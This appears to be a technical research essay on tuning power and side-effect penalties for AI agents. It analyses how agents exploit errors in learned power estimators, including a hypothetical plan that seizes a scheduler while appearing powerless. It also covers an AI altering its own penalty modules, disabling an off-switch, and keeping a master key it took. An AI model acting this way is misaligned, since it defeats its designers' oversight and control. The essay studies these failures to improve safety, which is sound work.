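Every learned estimator makes errors, but many of these errors don't lead to plans like C. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a measure that differs from the truth by a constant. Such a measure ranks every output correctly, so selecting harder on it cannot systematically make the results worse. If the estimator underestimated the power of all four plans by 3 units, every score would rise by 3λ and the agent would choose the same plan. If it estimated every plan's power at half the true value, the effect would be the same as halving λ.

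Random errors also do less damage than one might expect. Suppose the agent chooses among many plans whose task reward, true power and estimation error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σ\_U, σ\_P and σ\_e. If the winning plan's score is z standard deviations above the average, its expected true power differs from the average by

−λσ\_P²z / √(σ\_U² + λ²(σ\_P² + σ\_e²))

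This is the covariance between power and score, −λσ\_P², divided by the standard deviation of the score and multiplied by z. The table sets all three standard deviations to 1 and z to 3, about the value for the best of several hundred plans. Each entry is the expected difference from the average plan.

| λ | Task reward | Estimated power | True power | True power with a perfect estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
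| 0.1 | +2.97 | −0.59 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −3.46 | −1.73 | −2.12 |
| 10 | +0.21 | −4.23 | −2.12 | −2.99 |

Estimated power falls twice as far as true power, so half of the apparent reduction is error. But true power keeps falling as λ rises. Even if the errors varied three times as much as true power, a very large λ would still bring true power 0.95 below the average. Independent normal noise therefore makes the penalty less effective but never counterproductive.

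*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for any measure that equals a goal plus an independent normal error. As selection gets stricter, the correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates goes to zero, but extremely slowly. By the paper's rough rule, if the error's standard deviation is a quarter of the goal's, the measure stays informative until selection keeps fewer than about 1 in 3,000 candidates.

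For a power penalty, the goal is the score the designers intended, U − λP, and the error is −λe, so the size of the error relative to the goal depends on λ. In the example, the error's standard deviation is 10% of the goal's at λ = 0.1, 71% at λ = 1 and 99.5% at λ = 10. Raising λ makes the score a noisier measure of what the designers want, even though the estimator hasn't changed.

### Heavy-tailed errors

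If the errors are normally distributed, very large ones are so rare that the highest-scoring plan usually combines a moderate error with some true value. A heavy-tailed distribution falls off more slowly than any exponential, so a few errors are enormous. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains that a very high sum of true value and error then tends to come almost entirely from one of the two.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give exact conditions under which the error takes over. They let an optimiser select for V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and they assume that:

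- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential. This means that the probability that two independent draws of X add up to more than x approaches twice the probability that a single draw exceeds x, as x grows.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some p > 1, the ratio t^p × Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

Under these conditions, the expected true value of outcomes that score above a threshold t approaches the average of V as t rises. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". Conversely, they prove that if V and X are independent, V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) goes to zero as t rises, then the expected true value grows without limit.

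In a power penalty, X is −λe, so only the tail of the underestimates matters. Huge overestimates just deter the agent from some plans. If task reward and true power are normally distributed and the underestimates follow a power law, the conditions for catastrophic Goodhart hold for every positive λ. With a smaller λ, it takes stronger selection for errors to dominate, but they always do once selection is strong enough.

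El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, stricter selection first improves the goal, then makes it fall sharply back to where it began. They suggest that with thick tails, selection can become counterproductive once the fraction of candidates kept is smaller than the ratio of the error's standard deviation to that of the goal. With a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, that fraction is 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

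One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected that a result no worse than the average isn't a catastrophe, since that is where the optimiser started. Someone replied, agreeing that independent errors can't make the outcome worse than average, but arguing that the average can itself be terrible if it means putting the world in a random state. For a power penalty, the objection is mostly right. Independent errors, however heavy their tails, leave the agent with the power of an average plan. Plan C has almost as much power as plan A, so independent errors alone can't explain it.

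#### KL penalties and best-of-n

Keeping the agent close to its original behaviour may not limit these errors. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on a learned model of human preferences, developers usually subtract from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. Kwa and colleagues prove, without assuming independence, that if the original model's measured rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high measured reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

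A policy can raise its average reward with little KL divergence if extreme outputs are not too rare in the original model. Suppose the original model has a one in a billion chance of an output with a reward above 1,000. A policy that raises the chance to 1 in 200 gains at least 5 in average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.07 nats. If the probability of high rewards fell exponentially, the original chance would be around e^−1000, and raising it to 1 in 200 would take about 5 nats.

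Best-of-n selection is safer in this respect, because it can multiply the probability of any output by at most n. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n selection avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart when rewards are sub-Weibull, meaning their tails fall at least as fast as exp(−(x/C)^θ) for some positive C and θ. This condition allows some heavy tails but excludes power laws. The theorem also requires n to be at most e^ε for a fixed budget ε, and assumes that some mapping, possibly random, can turn the distribution of scores back into the distribution of outputs.

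#### Are real errors heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 outputs of the chat model Llama 7B with the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores were mostly close to normally distributed, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for sequences that Starling would score highly. The chat model was so unlikely to produce the sequences the search found that producing the best one 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats of KL divergence, for a gain in average reward of less than 0.03.

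This is mildly reassuring for those two models, though light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed too. But the models score chat responses. Estimators of power could have heavy-tailed errors, and the usual accuracy figures wouldn't reveal them. For example, an estimator that was exact on 999 of 1,000 states and 5 bits too low on the other would have the same root-mean-square error as Song and colleagues' estimator had on the Tower of Hanoi.

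### Errors that depend on the plan

The independence assumption is the weakest part of these models. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* points out that people usually worry about measures that work in familiar situations and fail in unfamiliar ones. For example, smiles indicate happy people in ordinary life, but not in a world with more artificial smiling faces than people. Similarly, the estimator in the example works for agents that log in to machines directly but fails for one that controls the scheduler.

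Correlation can make the penalty backfire even with normal distributions. If c is the covariance between the error and true power, the expected shift in true power becomes

−λ(σ\_P² + c)z / √(σ\_U² + λ²(σ\_P² + σ\_e² + 2c))

This is positive when c is below −σ\_P², that is, when the underestimates grow faster than power. Suppose σ\_e is 2, the correlation between error and power is −0.9, and the other figures are as before. Raising λ then increases the agent's power. The winning plan's true power is 0.24 above the average at λ = 0.1, 1.55 above at λ = 1 and 2.02 above at λ = 10.

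Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a condition that rules this out. For a jointly normal goal and error with variances a and b and covariance c, they prove that if a is greater than b, the expected goal among candidates that score above a high threshold m grows like

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If true power and the errors in its estimate are jointly normal, and the errors vary less than true power, then a power penalty with a very large λ can't backfire, however the two are correlated. This is because their covariance c can't be more negative than −√(ab), where a is the variance of true power and b is the variance of the errors, so a + c stays positive when a is greater than b.

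An estimator that violated the condition as badly as the one in the example would be easy to catch, because it would tend to rank ordinary plans backwards. Errors that correlate with task reward are harder to notice. Suppose all the standard deviations are 1 and the error has a correlation of 0.9 with task reward, so the estimator tends to overrate the power of valuable plans and underrate that of worthless ones. The winning plan's true power is then 0.33 below the average at λ = 0.1, 2.74 below at λ = 1 and 2.22 below at λ = 10. At λ = 1, the errors cancel most of the differences in task reward, so the agent selects mainly on true power. At λ = 10, the errors outweigh the task reward, so the penalty lowers true power less than it does at λ = 1.

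The danger is greater when accuracy varies from plan to plan. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. An outcome that scores above 6 is over a million times more likely to have a V in that range and a large error than a V above 6. Kwa and colleagues put the expected true value under extreme selection at 0. The correct limit is 1, because the selected outcomes have true values close to 1, but their conclusion still holds. If the error had a standard deviation of 2 everywhere, the expected true value would grow without limit as selection became stronger, so removing the error for values outside −1 to 1 makes the outcome worse.

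El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case. The error averages zero and has the same variance for every value of the goal, but its tail gets thicker as the goal gets worse. Strong selection then drives the expected goal towards minus infinity. A power estimator with errors like these would make its largest rare errors on the most powerful plans, and designers who checked the average and variance of its errors at each level of power would find nothing wrong.

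Thicker tails aren't always worse, because how errors relate to the goal can matter more than how often large errors occur. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors go with small values of the goal, and selection drives the expected goal to zero, its minimum. This happens faster when the error's tail is lighter.

A single wrong number can cause large errors of this kind. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how strongly past content shapes a user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, measured satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. Yet the version with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the simulation as suggestive, and it does not show how common such failures are.

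An agent may also be able to create errors in the estimate. Armstrong and Levinstein noted in 2015 that the AI calculates the penalty itself, using its own probability modules, and asked what would happen if it modified them. They were not fully reassured by the argument that an AI committed to low impact would keep its future versions committed too. If the designers define the penalty as the output of a particular component, the AI can change that component, and it might also change how the inputs are processed before they reach it.

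An AI that calculates its impact honestly can still underestimate it out of ignorance. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals, the penalty compares the probabilities of many events with the AI switched on and with it off. If the AI can't predict an event, the two probabilities will be close. They count this as an advantage, because the AI isn't penalized for effects it did not intend. But a plan with large, unpredictable consequences can also have a low estimated impact.

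They also see a reason for optimism, because their penalty would track millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. A high-impact plan would have to appear to leave all of them undisturbed. This protection is strongest if errors in the estimates are independent, but the same modules predict every quantity, so one false belief could lower many estimates at once.

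### Do underestimated plans earn enough?

To beat doing nothing, a plan whose power is underestimated must still earn more than λ times its estimated power. For plan C, that means more than 2 at λ = 4 and more than 5 at λ = 10. If no underestimated plan clears this threshold, a large λ makes the agent do nothing.

When the estimator underestimates a plan's power, the plan's true power is still some reason to expect it to earn reward. Control of the network helps the agent process data whether or not the estimator detects that control. But the steps that hide power from the estimator may waste time. As λ rises, the agent also gives up more reward to avoid each unit of estimated power, so it tends towards plans that look almost powerless and earn little. A larger λ therefore limits how useful an agent that exploits these errors is, but not how much power it has.

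If estimates can be negative, a plan can outscore doing nothing without earning any task reward. For example, a plan with zero reward and an estimated power of −0.1 scores 0.1λ, which beats doing nothing at every positive λ. Estimates can be negative if the penalty is signed, or because of statistical error in an estimator like Song and colleagues'. AUP prevents this by taking an absolute value.

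The shape of the penalty also affects how much reward the agent gives up. In *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) suggest that combining several objectives non-linearly could keep an agent from optimizing any one measure too hard, although they did not test this. One of their formulas squares the penalty term. In the example, squaring estimated power would make the agent choose plan B when λ is between about 0.04 and 0.27, and plan C when it is between 0.27 and 20. Their suggestion requires several somewhat uncorrelated measures, and squaring a single estimate doesn't correct its errors.

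### Does optimisation find the plans?

An agent has to encounter an error before it can exploit it. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying plan C by accident in each episode. In a run of 6,000 episodes, the length Turner and colleagues used for their grid worlds, it would have about a 6% chance of trying the plan at least once. In a million episodes, it would try the plan about ten times, and at a large λ each attempt would make the next more likely.

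*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the strength of optimisation decides the outcome. A model chooses among three outputs:

| Output | Original probability | True acceptability | Measured reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Average acceptability starts at 0.743. RLHF multiplies each probability by exp(reward/τ) and rescales, where a smaller τ means stronger optimisation. At τ = 0.05, the model mostly drops the second output in favour of the first, and average acceptability rises to about 0.86 even though the error is already present. At τ = 0.01, it falls to about 0.78 as the third output becomes more common. As τ approaches zero, the model produces only the third output and acceptability falls to 0.4.

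The search for high scores can happen without training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a prompt change that raised a score for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking wording, while the model identified defects no more precisely. The paper also cites theoretical work in which an imperfect measure can lead to steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery. Knowing that the estimate contains an error is therefore not enough to predict the effect of stronger optimisation.

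Designers can limit the search or check its results. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes comparing the ranking by score with true quality within a fixed pool of candidates, and using separate held-out data to decide how many candidates to select from. For a power penalty, this would require an independent measure of power for at least some of the top-scoring plans. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* also describes a 2025 theorem by Cassidy Laidlaw, which bounds the gap between measured and true reward when their correlation is above a minimum and the new policy's chi-squared divergence from the old one is below a maximum. Chi-squared divergence penalises large increases in the probability of rare outcomes much more heavily than KL divergence does. According to the comment, this constraint is quite restrictive and will probably help only when the original policy is already capable.

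More capable agents can reach more plans, so more errors in the penalty estimate can affect what they choose. Even if λ = 1 works for an agent that never discovers the scheduler, a more capable agent with the same estimator and λ may choose plan C. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that unless a proxy reward contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises it will do worse than a policy chosen with no such information. It also proves that even a proxy with little information can be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. Experiments that vary the weight on a learned penalty could measure how often training finds plans like C.

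## When a large coefficient produces inaction instead

An agent with a large λ may do nothing. Naiff and Goel expect this whenever the coefficient is too high. In the example, it happens once λ exceeds 10, because even plan C then scores lower than doing nothing. A large λ pushes the agent towards the option with the lowest estimated penalty, which may be doing nothing or a plan like C, depending on the form of the penalty and the estimator's errors.

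### Why doing nothing costs exactly zero

When the agent chooses the no-op, the AUP term for each auxiliary goal becomes

|Qᵢ(s,no-op) − Qᵢ(s,no-op)| = 0

Waiting gets a penalty of zero even if the learned values are badly wrong, because the agent subtracts its estimate for waiting from that same estimate. If the delivery robot estimated its attainable utility for the greenhouse after waiting at 400 instead of 4, every other action would seem to have a very large effect, but the penalty for waiting would still be zero.

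Any plan with a positive estimated penalty therefore scores lower than doing nothing once λ is large enough. The threshold is the switching value between that plan and doing nothing, which is 3 for plan B. If there are finitely many plans, then above the highest threshold the agent chooses only among plans with an estimated penalty of zero.

Whether the penalty for doing nothing is exactly zero depends on the comparison point. Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that same step, partly so that doing nothing never incurs a penalty. A penalty on departures from the starting state can penalize inaction, because the world changes while the agent waits. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) built a miniature restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry diner. Agents with an attainable-utility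 penalty measured from the starting state took the dish off the belt, since letting the diner eat it would have been an irreversible change. They did this even with the best of the eight coefficients the researchers tried, which ranged from 0.1 to 300.

Random errors make inaction more likely under a difference penalty. Suppose the robot has a route that changes neither of its attainable utilities, but it estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.5. The two errors in each comparison rarely cancel, and because the penalty uses the absolute value, any difference between them adds to it. Each goal seems to change by 0.56 on average, so with two goals and a scale of 10, the harmless route gets an average penalty of about 0.11 before it is multiplied by λ. Once λ exceeds about 9, the weighted penalty is larger than the reward of 1 for a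 delivery, and the robot does better by staying inactive.

Real disturbances can have the same effect. Lindner and colleagues point out that in chaotic environments, where small perturbations grow, almost any action leads to a very different future from inaction. They predict that an agent there will do nothing unless λ is small, and that a small λ may not restrain it enough. Suppose such incidental changes add 10 to the penalty of every plan except doing nothing. Plan A now scores 10 − 20λ and plan B scores 6 − 12λ. Both scores reach zero at λ = 0.5, so the agent takes over the network if λ is below 0.5 and does nothing if λ is above it. Better prediction makes this worse, because an agent that can foresee more of an action's consequences gives that action a larger penalty.

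An inactive agent also keeps whatever power it already has. If the robot has taken the master key, its attainable utilities while it waits are 7 and 5, and waiting incurs no penalty. Putting the key back would return them to 4 and 6. AUP counts this as a total change of 4 and divides it by a scale of 12, which gives a penalty of 0.33. If designers raise λ after the robot has taken the key, they therefore give it a reason to keep it.

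### Actions the estimator cannot distinguish from doing nothing

The no-op may not be the only action with zero penalty. If the estimator gives another action the same attainable utilities as the no-op, that action's penalty is also zero, and no value of λ can deter the agent from taking it. This can happen when the estimator's inputs leave out whatever the action changed. For example, if the inputs record only which machines the agent has logged in to, the estimator will return the same values whether or not the agent controls the scheduler.

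In that case plan C has an estimated power of 0 instead of 0.5. It earns 5, and with no penalty it scores 5 at every λ. At λ = 0.5, plans A and B also score 5, so all three tie. The agent chooses plan A at every lower λ and plan C at every higher one. It no longer prefers plan B at any λ, and no λ is high enough to make it do nothing.

This undermines a common way of choosing the coefficient. Naiff and Goel describe starting with a λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent completes the task. Designers who started at λ = 1,000 would find the agent already earning 5 with an estimated power of 0, and they might well conclude that their first setting was excellent.

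A near tie is almost as bad as an exact tie. If plan C's estimated power were 0.005, λ would have to exceed 1,000 before the agent preferred to do nothing. AUP's off-switch problem is a near tie, because dividing the raw penalty of 1 by a scale of 249 leaves about 0.004. For that penalty alone to outweigh a task reward of 1, λ would have to exceed 249.

In experiments with random auxiliary goals, Turner and colleagues found that the version of AUP without simulated rollouts left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. Above that value, the penalty for reaching the goal also exceeds the reward, so the agent probably left the switch alone because it could gain no net reward by staying on.

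A plan can also incur almost no penalty when the estimator is perfect. Naiff and Goel discuss an agent that builds a second agent and lets it act independently. A penalty on the first agent's abilities doesn't count what the second can do. The first agent might achieve the same result by persuading a person to act for it. Raising λ is just as futile in these cases, where the fault is in the measure rather than the estimate.

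### Signed and level penalties

Under a signed penalty, the no-op's penalty is still zero, but other plans can have negative penalties. Suppose the estimator puts plan C's penalty at −1, as if taking over the scheduler had made the agent less powerful. The plan's score is then 5 + λ. It overtakes plan A at λ = 5/11, or about 0.45, before plan B can become the highest-scoring plan. Its lead over doing nothing is also 5 + λ, so it grows as the designers raise the coefficient.

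The last three columns of this table show the same plan C, with a true power of 9, under three different estimates.

| λ | Plan A | Plan B | Plan N | Plan C, estimate 0.5 | Plan C, estimate 0 | Plan C, estimate −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | 5.2 | 0 | 4.8 | 5 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 20 | −190 | −34 | 0 | −5 | 5 | 25 |

If the penalty used the absolute value of the change, an apparent change of −1 would be penalized as much as a change of +1. Plan C would score 5 − λ, so the agent would choose to do nothing once λ passed 5. Designers could instead count apparent losses as zero, which would remove the bonus but leave plan C with a score of 5 at every λ.

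A large coefficient on a signed penalty can make an agent prefer to destroy itself, even without estimation errors. Suppose the robot in the corridor can drive off a loading dock and wreck itself. Both attainable utilities fall to 0, a correctly measured change of −10 on a scale of 10, so the robot earns a bonus of λ. Going through the fire door earns 1 + 0.3λ. For this single choice, the robot prefers to wreck itself when λ exceeds about 1.43. Turner and colleagues want an agent that accepts shutdown but has no incentive to shut itself down, and a large signed penalty creates that incentive.

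A level penalty doesn't guarantee any action a penalty of zero. It penalizes the estimated power of whatever state the agent is in, including an idle one, so errors in the idle state's estimate no longer cancel. Suppose the estimator assigns doing nothing a power of 1 instead of 0, while plan C keeps its original estimate of 0.5. Doing nothing then scores −λ and plan C scores 5 − 0.5λ, so plan C scores higher at every λ.

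As λ grows, an agent with a level penalty increasingly favors the reachable state with the lowest estimated power. The agent may actually have little power in that state, as when it has shut itself down, or the estimator may have missed the power it has there. Statistical bias can also determine which state has the lowest estimate. Song and colleagues' estimator gave invalid passwords a negative average score, so an agent with a very large level penalty on that score would choose typing wrong passwords over any action that the estimator correctly scored at zero.

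### When doing nothing is dangerous

Inaction is a safe failure for a cleaning robot but not for a car in motion. Lindner and colleagues note that if a system driving on a highway does nothing, the car will probably crash. Comparing the system's actions with never having acted doesn't solve the problem if it took over from a human driver, because the car was already moving when the system took control.

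A large power penalty then favours the crash. Suppose that steering round a bend leaves the car with attainable utilities of 8 and 6 for two destinations, while doing nothing wrecks it and leaves 0.5 for each. The differences are 7.5 and 5.5, so with a scale of 1 the AUP penalty for steering is 13. If the rest of the trip is worth 1, the system prefers to crash once λ exceeds 1/13, or about 0.08. A task reward of −100 for crashing would raise the threshold to about 7.8. Signed and level penalties have the same thresholds, because steering leaves the car with 13 more units of power than crashing does. The estimates are all correct, and a wrecked car does have very little power.

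The comparison also distorts what the system does while it is still driving. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing always means a crash. The system incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. If an auxiliary goal involves the coffee, AUP even adds a penalty for not spilling it, because AUP uses the absolute value of the difference and keeping the cup upright counts as a change from the crash.

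*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) defends this use of a default. Its baseline represents what would happen anyway, which need not be safe, and is meant to keep the agent from interfering with events it did not cause. This is a reasonable way to decide which effects to attribute to an agent, but it guarantees nothing about what the agent will do at a large λ.

Designers can choose a different baseline for the penalty, which changes which action has exactly zero penalty. If the penalty compares each action with following the road, then following the road incurs no penalty and a large λ makes the car stay in its lane. Krakovna and colleagues suggest this baseline but say that such baselines are hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues consider using expert knowledge to design a safe default policy, which takes time and isn't always feasible.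 They regard the problem as unsolved for tasks that need continuous control.

### Training on a penalty alone

Dividing every plan's score by λ gives U/λ − P̂ and doesn't change which plan scores highest. As λ grows, the task reward term U/λ shrinks towards zero, and the score depends almost entirely on the penalty. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, tested the effect of removing the task reward from training completely.

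They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open language model, to prove theorems from miniF2F, a collection of olympiad-style problems. The model wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks each step. Li and Shi compared five training signals, with three runs, or seeds, for each:

- credit for any valid proof step
- credit for steps that reduced what remained to be proved
- the same progress credit, but only if the proof eventually succeeded
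- a penalty for steps that caused an error, with no other reward
- that penalty together with a credit

The model kept solving problems on every seed under each of the three signals without a penalty. With the penalty alone, success fell to essentially zero on every seed, because the easiest way to avoid errors was not to attempt a proof. With the penalty and credit together, the model collapsed on two seeds and reached perfect success on the third. Li and Shi warn that the sizes of these effects are noisy, and they draw conclusions only about which signals kept the model solving problems.

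The experiment is good evidence that training can lead to inaction, but it doesn't quite test a large λ. A flawless proof and no proof at all both incur a penalty of zero, so a pure penalty gives training no reason to prefer the proof. With any finite λ, the proof would score higher, just as plan C scores higher than doing nothing when both have an estimated power of 0. Li and Shi also penalised errors that software could check exactly. They did not penalise power or use a learned estimate in this comparison, so a faulty estimator can't have caused the collapse.

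Their account of training suggests that an agent can also stop acting at a modest λ. Their method has the model attempt the same problem several times, then reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all earn the same task reward, so their scores differ only by the penalty. The attempt that did least may then score highest, whatever the value of λ. An agent that can't yet do its task is therefore at particular risk of learning to do nothing.

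Li and Shi advise against replacing exact checks with a learned judge of compliance, because the agent would then game the judge instead. They had a model judge its own behaviour on customer-service tasks. The judge caught every violation, but about 6% of the violations it reported were false. Training against it left the agent with 0.94 violations per episode and no successes. An exact rule with the same reward structure brought violations down to 0.38 and average success up to 0.33, although the spread between seeds is consistent with one perfect seed and two complete failures.

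On an airline customer-service benchmark, self-criticism predicted failures better than written rules did, but training reward went to zero when Li and Shi used self-criticism as the penalty. These results show that a judge can be accurate and still be a poor training signal. They are weaker evidence of gaming, since Li and Shi attribute the failure to the false reports and do not show the agent learning to deceive the judge. A coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under Li and Shi's direction, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

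### Telling the outcomes apart

A low estimated power could mean that the penalty is working, that the agent is exploiting an error, or that it has stopped acting. Designers can distinguish these by reading the estimate alongside the task reward and an independent measure, an assessment of power or side effects that plays no part in the agent's objective. If the independent measure is accurate, the four original plans give these readings:

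| Outcome | Task reward | Estimated power | Independent measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking despite the penalty (plan A) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Intended behaviour (plan B) | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Exploitation of the estimator (plan C) | 5 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Inaction (plan N) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Evaluators need the independent measure to distinguish plan C from a slightly more cautious version of plan B. They also need the task reward, because without it an agent that does nothing looks safest.

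Li and Shi tested a penalty for destructive commands on TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks by typing shell commands. Adding the penalty to the task reward cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Task success was low in both cases, at 12% without the penalty and 10% with it, a difference well within the variation between seeds. The agent's productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13 per episode, which rules out inaction as the cause of the drop in violations. The agent could still have exploited errors in the penalty, because the violation count covers the same kind of behaviour as the penalty and would miss any damage outside the rules.

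Krakovna and colleagues used a measure closer to what is needed. Each of their environments has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that records whether the agent completed the task safely. They also used this function to choose the coefficient, which makes it slightly less independent, though picking the best of eight values gives little room for exploiting its errors. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) let each agent act for ten steps, then scored it on how well it could still pursue each of a set of goals it had never seen. The same calculation could check an agent's power, but only in a world small enough to solve exactly.

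The independent measure should cover side effects as well as power. A crashed car earns no task reward and has little power by any measure, so only a record of damage distinguishes it from a car that stayed parked. The independent measure must also make different errors from the penalty estimator. A second model trained on the same examples of agents logging in to machines would probably miss the scheduler too, but an engineer could list every computer on which the agent can start a job.

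## Experience with tuning attainable-utility and other impact penalties

Most published experience of tuning these coefficients comes from grid worlds with a few dozen states and from SafeLife, a puzzle game with billions of states. The researchers usually also measured side effects in a way the agent never saw, so readers can look for plans like C. Some penalties used learned estimates, but others used exact values, which show how much trouble a penalty can cause without estimation error.

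### AUP in small grid worlds

The original AUP experiments used five grid worlds, each designed to expose one kind of misbehaviour. By default, Turner and colleagues used a penalty weight λ of 0.67 and 30 random auxiliary goals, whose Q-values the agent learned in a table. They then varied λ, the discount factor and the number of goals. They scored each agent 1 for finishing its task and −2 for causing the side effect, but the agent never saw the −2.

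The agent trapped the crate in the corner when λ was small and never reached the goal when λ was above 1, but values in between avoided both failures. Turner and colleagues, like Naiff and Goel, suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent is useful.

In the off-switch world, this advice leads to the wrong setting. The agent can't reach the goal there without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is for it to fail at its task. AUP without simulated rollouts leaves the switch alone only when λ is above 1, so designers who lowered λ until that agent succeeded would go past every safe setting and end up with an agent that disables the switch.

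Five random auxiliary goals were enough for good results, which Turner and colleagues take as evidence that attainable utilities for different goals tend to rise and fall together. Computing the penalty with so few goals takes little compute, but the errors in the estimates may also be correlated across goals. The agent fills in the table of estimates for each goal from the same experience, so if it never explores some part of the world, its estimates there will be wrong for every goal.

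The discount factor affected the quality of the estimates. At low discount factors, the Q-values depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so just moving incurred a large penalty. In the crate world, performance peaked at a discount factor of about 0.996, then fell as the Q-values became harder to learn. Worse estimates therefore seem to have led to worse behaviour, but λ stayed at 0.67 throughout, so this part of the experiment doesn't test whether a larger λ makes the errors more harmful.

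Turner and colleagues also compared AUP with relative reachability, a penalty on the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each state. Besides the test worlds with the crate and the off-switch, they used worlds in which the agent should avoid bumping into a person, rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back, or let a pallet reach a person.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
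|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP with rollouts | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without rollouts | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, penalising losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
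| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Relative reachability used a λ of 0.2 and the AUP agents used 0.67, so their results are not fully comparable, but the coefficient probably doesn't explain why they differ. Relative reachability penalises only losses and compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. AUP agents with just one of these features failed the corresponding test even at 0.67. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used AUP's comparison point and absolute value.

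### The best coefficient for each penalty

Krakovna and colleagues searched more widely, trying eight coefficients from 0.1 to 300 on every combination of penalty and environment. Their tasks were worth up to 50, so this range corresponds to about 0.002 to 6 for a task worth 1.

The reported results include only the coefficient with the best hidden score, so a failure means that none of the eight coefficients worked. One penalty measured how hard it would be to return to the comparison state. It failed in the crate world with every comparison point, because moving the crate in either direction prevents an exact return and incurs the maximum penalty of 1. The agent therefore had no reason to push the crate somewhere recoverable. Relative reachability and attainable utility both distinguish the two directions, and agents with these penalties performed almost perfectly.

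Krakovna and colleagues had their agents learn the penalties from experience. An agent starts by assuming that it can't get from any state to any other, and it raises its estimate whenever it discovers a route. In a deterministic world, this estimate can be too low but never too high. If the agent destroys an option it has never discovered, the estimates being compared are both zero, so the loss incurs no penalty. The agents explored for 9,000 episodes, at first entirely at random, so they probably missed little in such small worlds.

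In one case, errors in the penalty estimates may have improved the agent's behaviour by luck. An agent penalised for the difference from never having acted has an incentive to put the vase back on the belt after rescuing it. With one version of the attainable-utility penalty, which counted only losses, the agent sometimes didn't do this. Krakovna and colleagues think the estimates for that version had probably not converged. They also left out attainable utility without discounting because its values had trouble converging.

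### Exact attainable utilities

In their 2022 work on side effect regularization, Turner and colleagues again used the crate world and the world with the pacing person. They used 20 auxiliary goals and computed the attainable utilities with policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it until it can't be improved further. The penalty therefore contained no learned value estimates.

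The researchers tried only one coefficient, 0.01. It isn't directly comparable to 0.67, because this version of AUP averages the raw changes in attainable utility without dividing them by a scale. They also multiplied the task reward by 1 − γ, or 0.004, so the reward for one step on the goal square equaled the penalty for an average change of 0.4 in attainable utilities that could be as high as 250.

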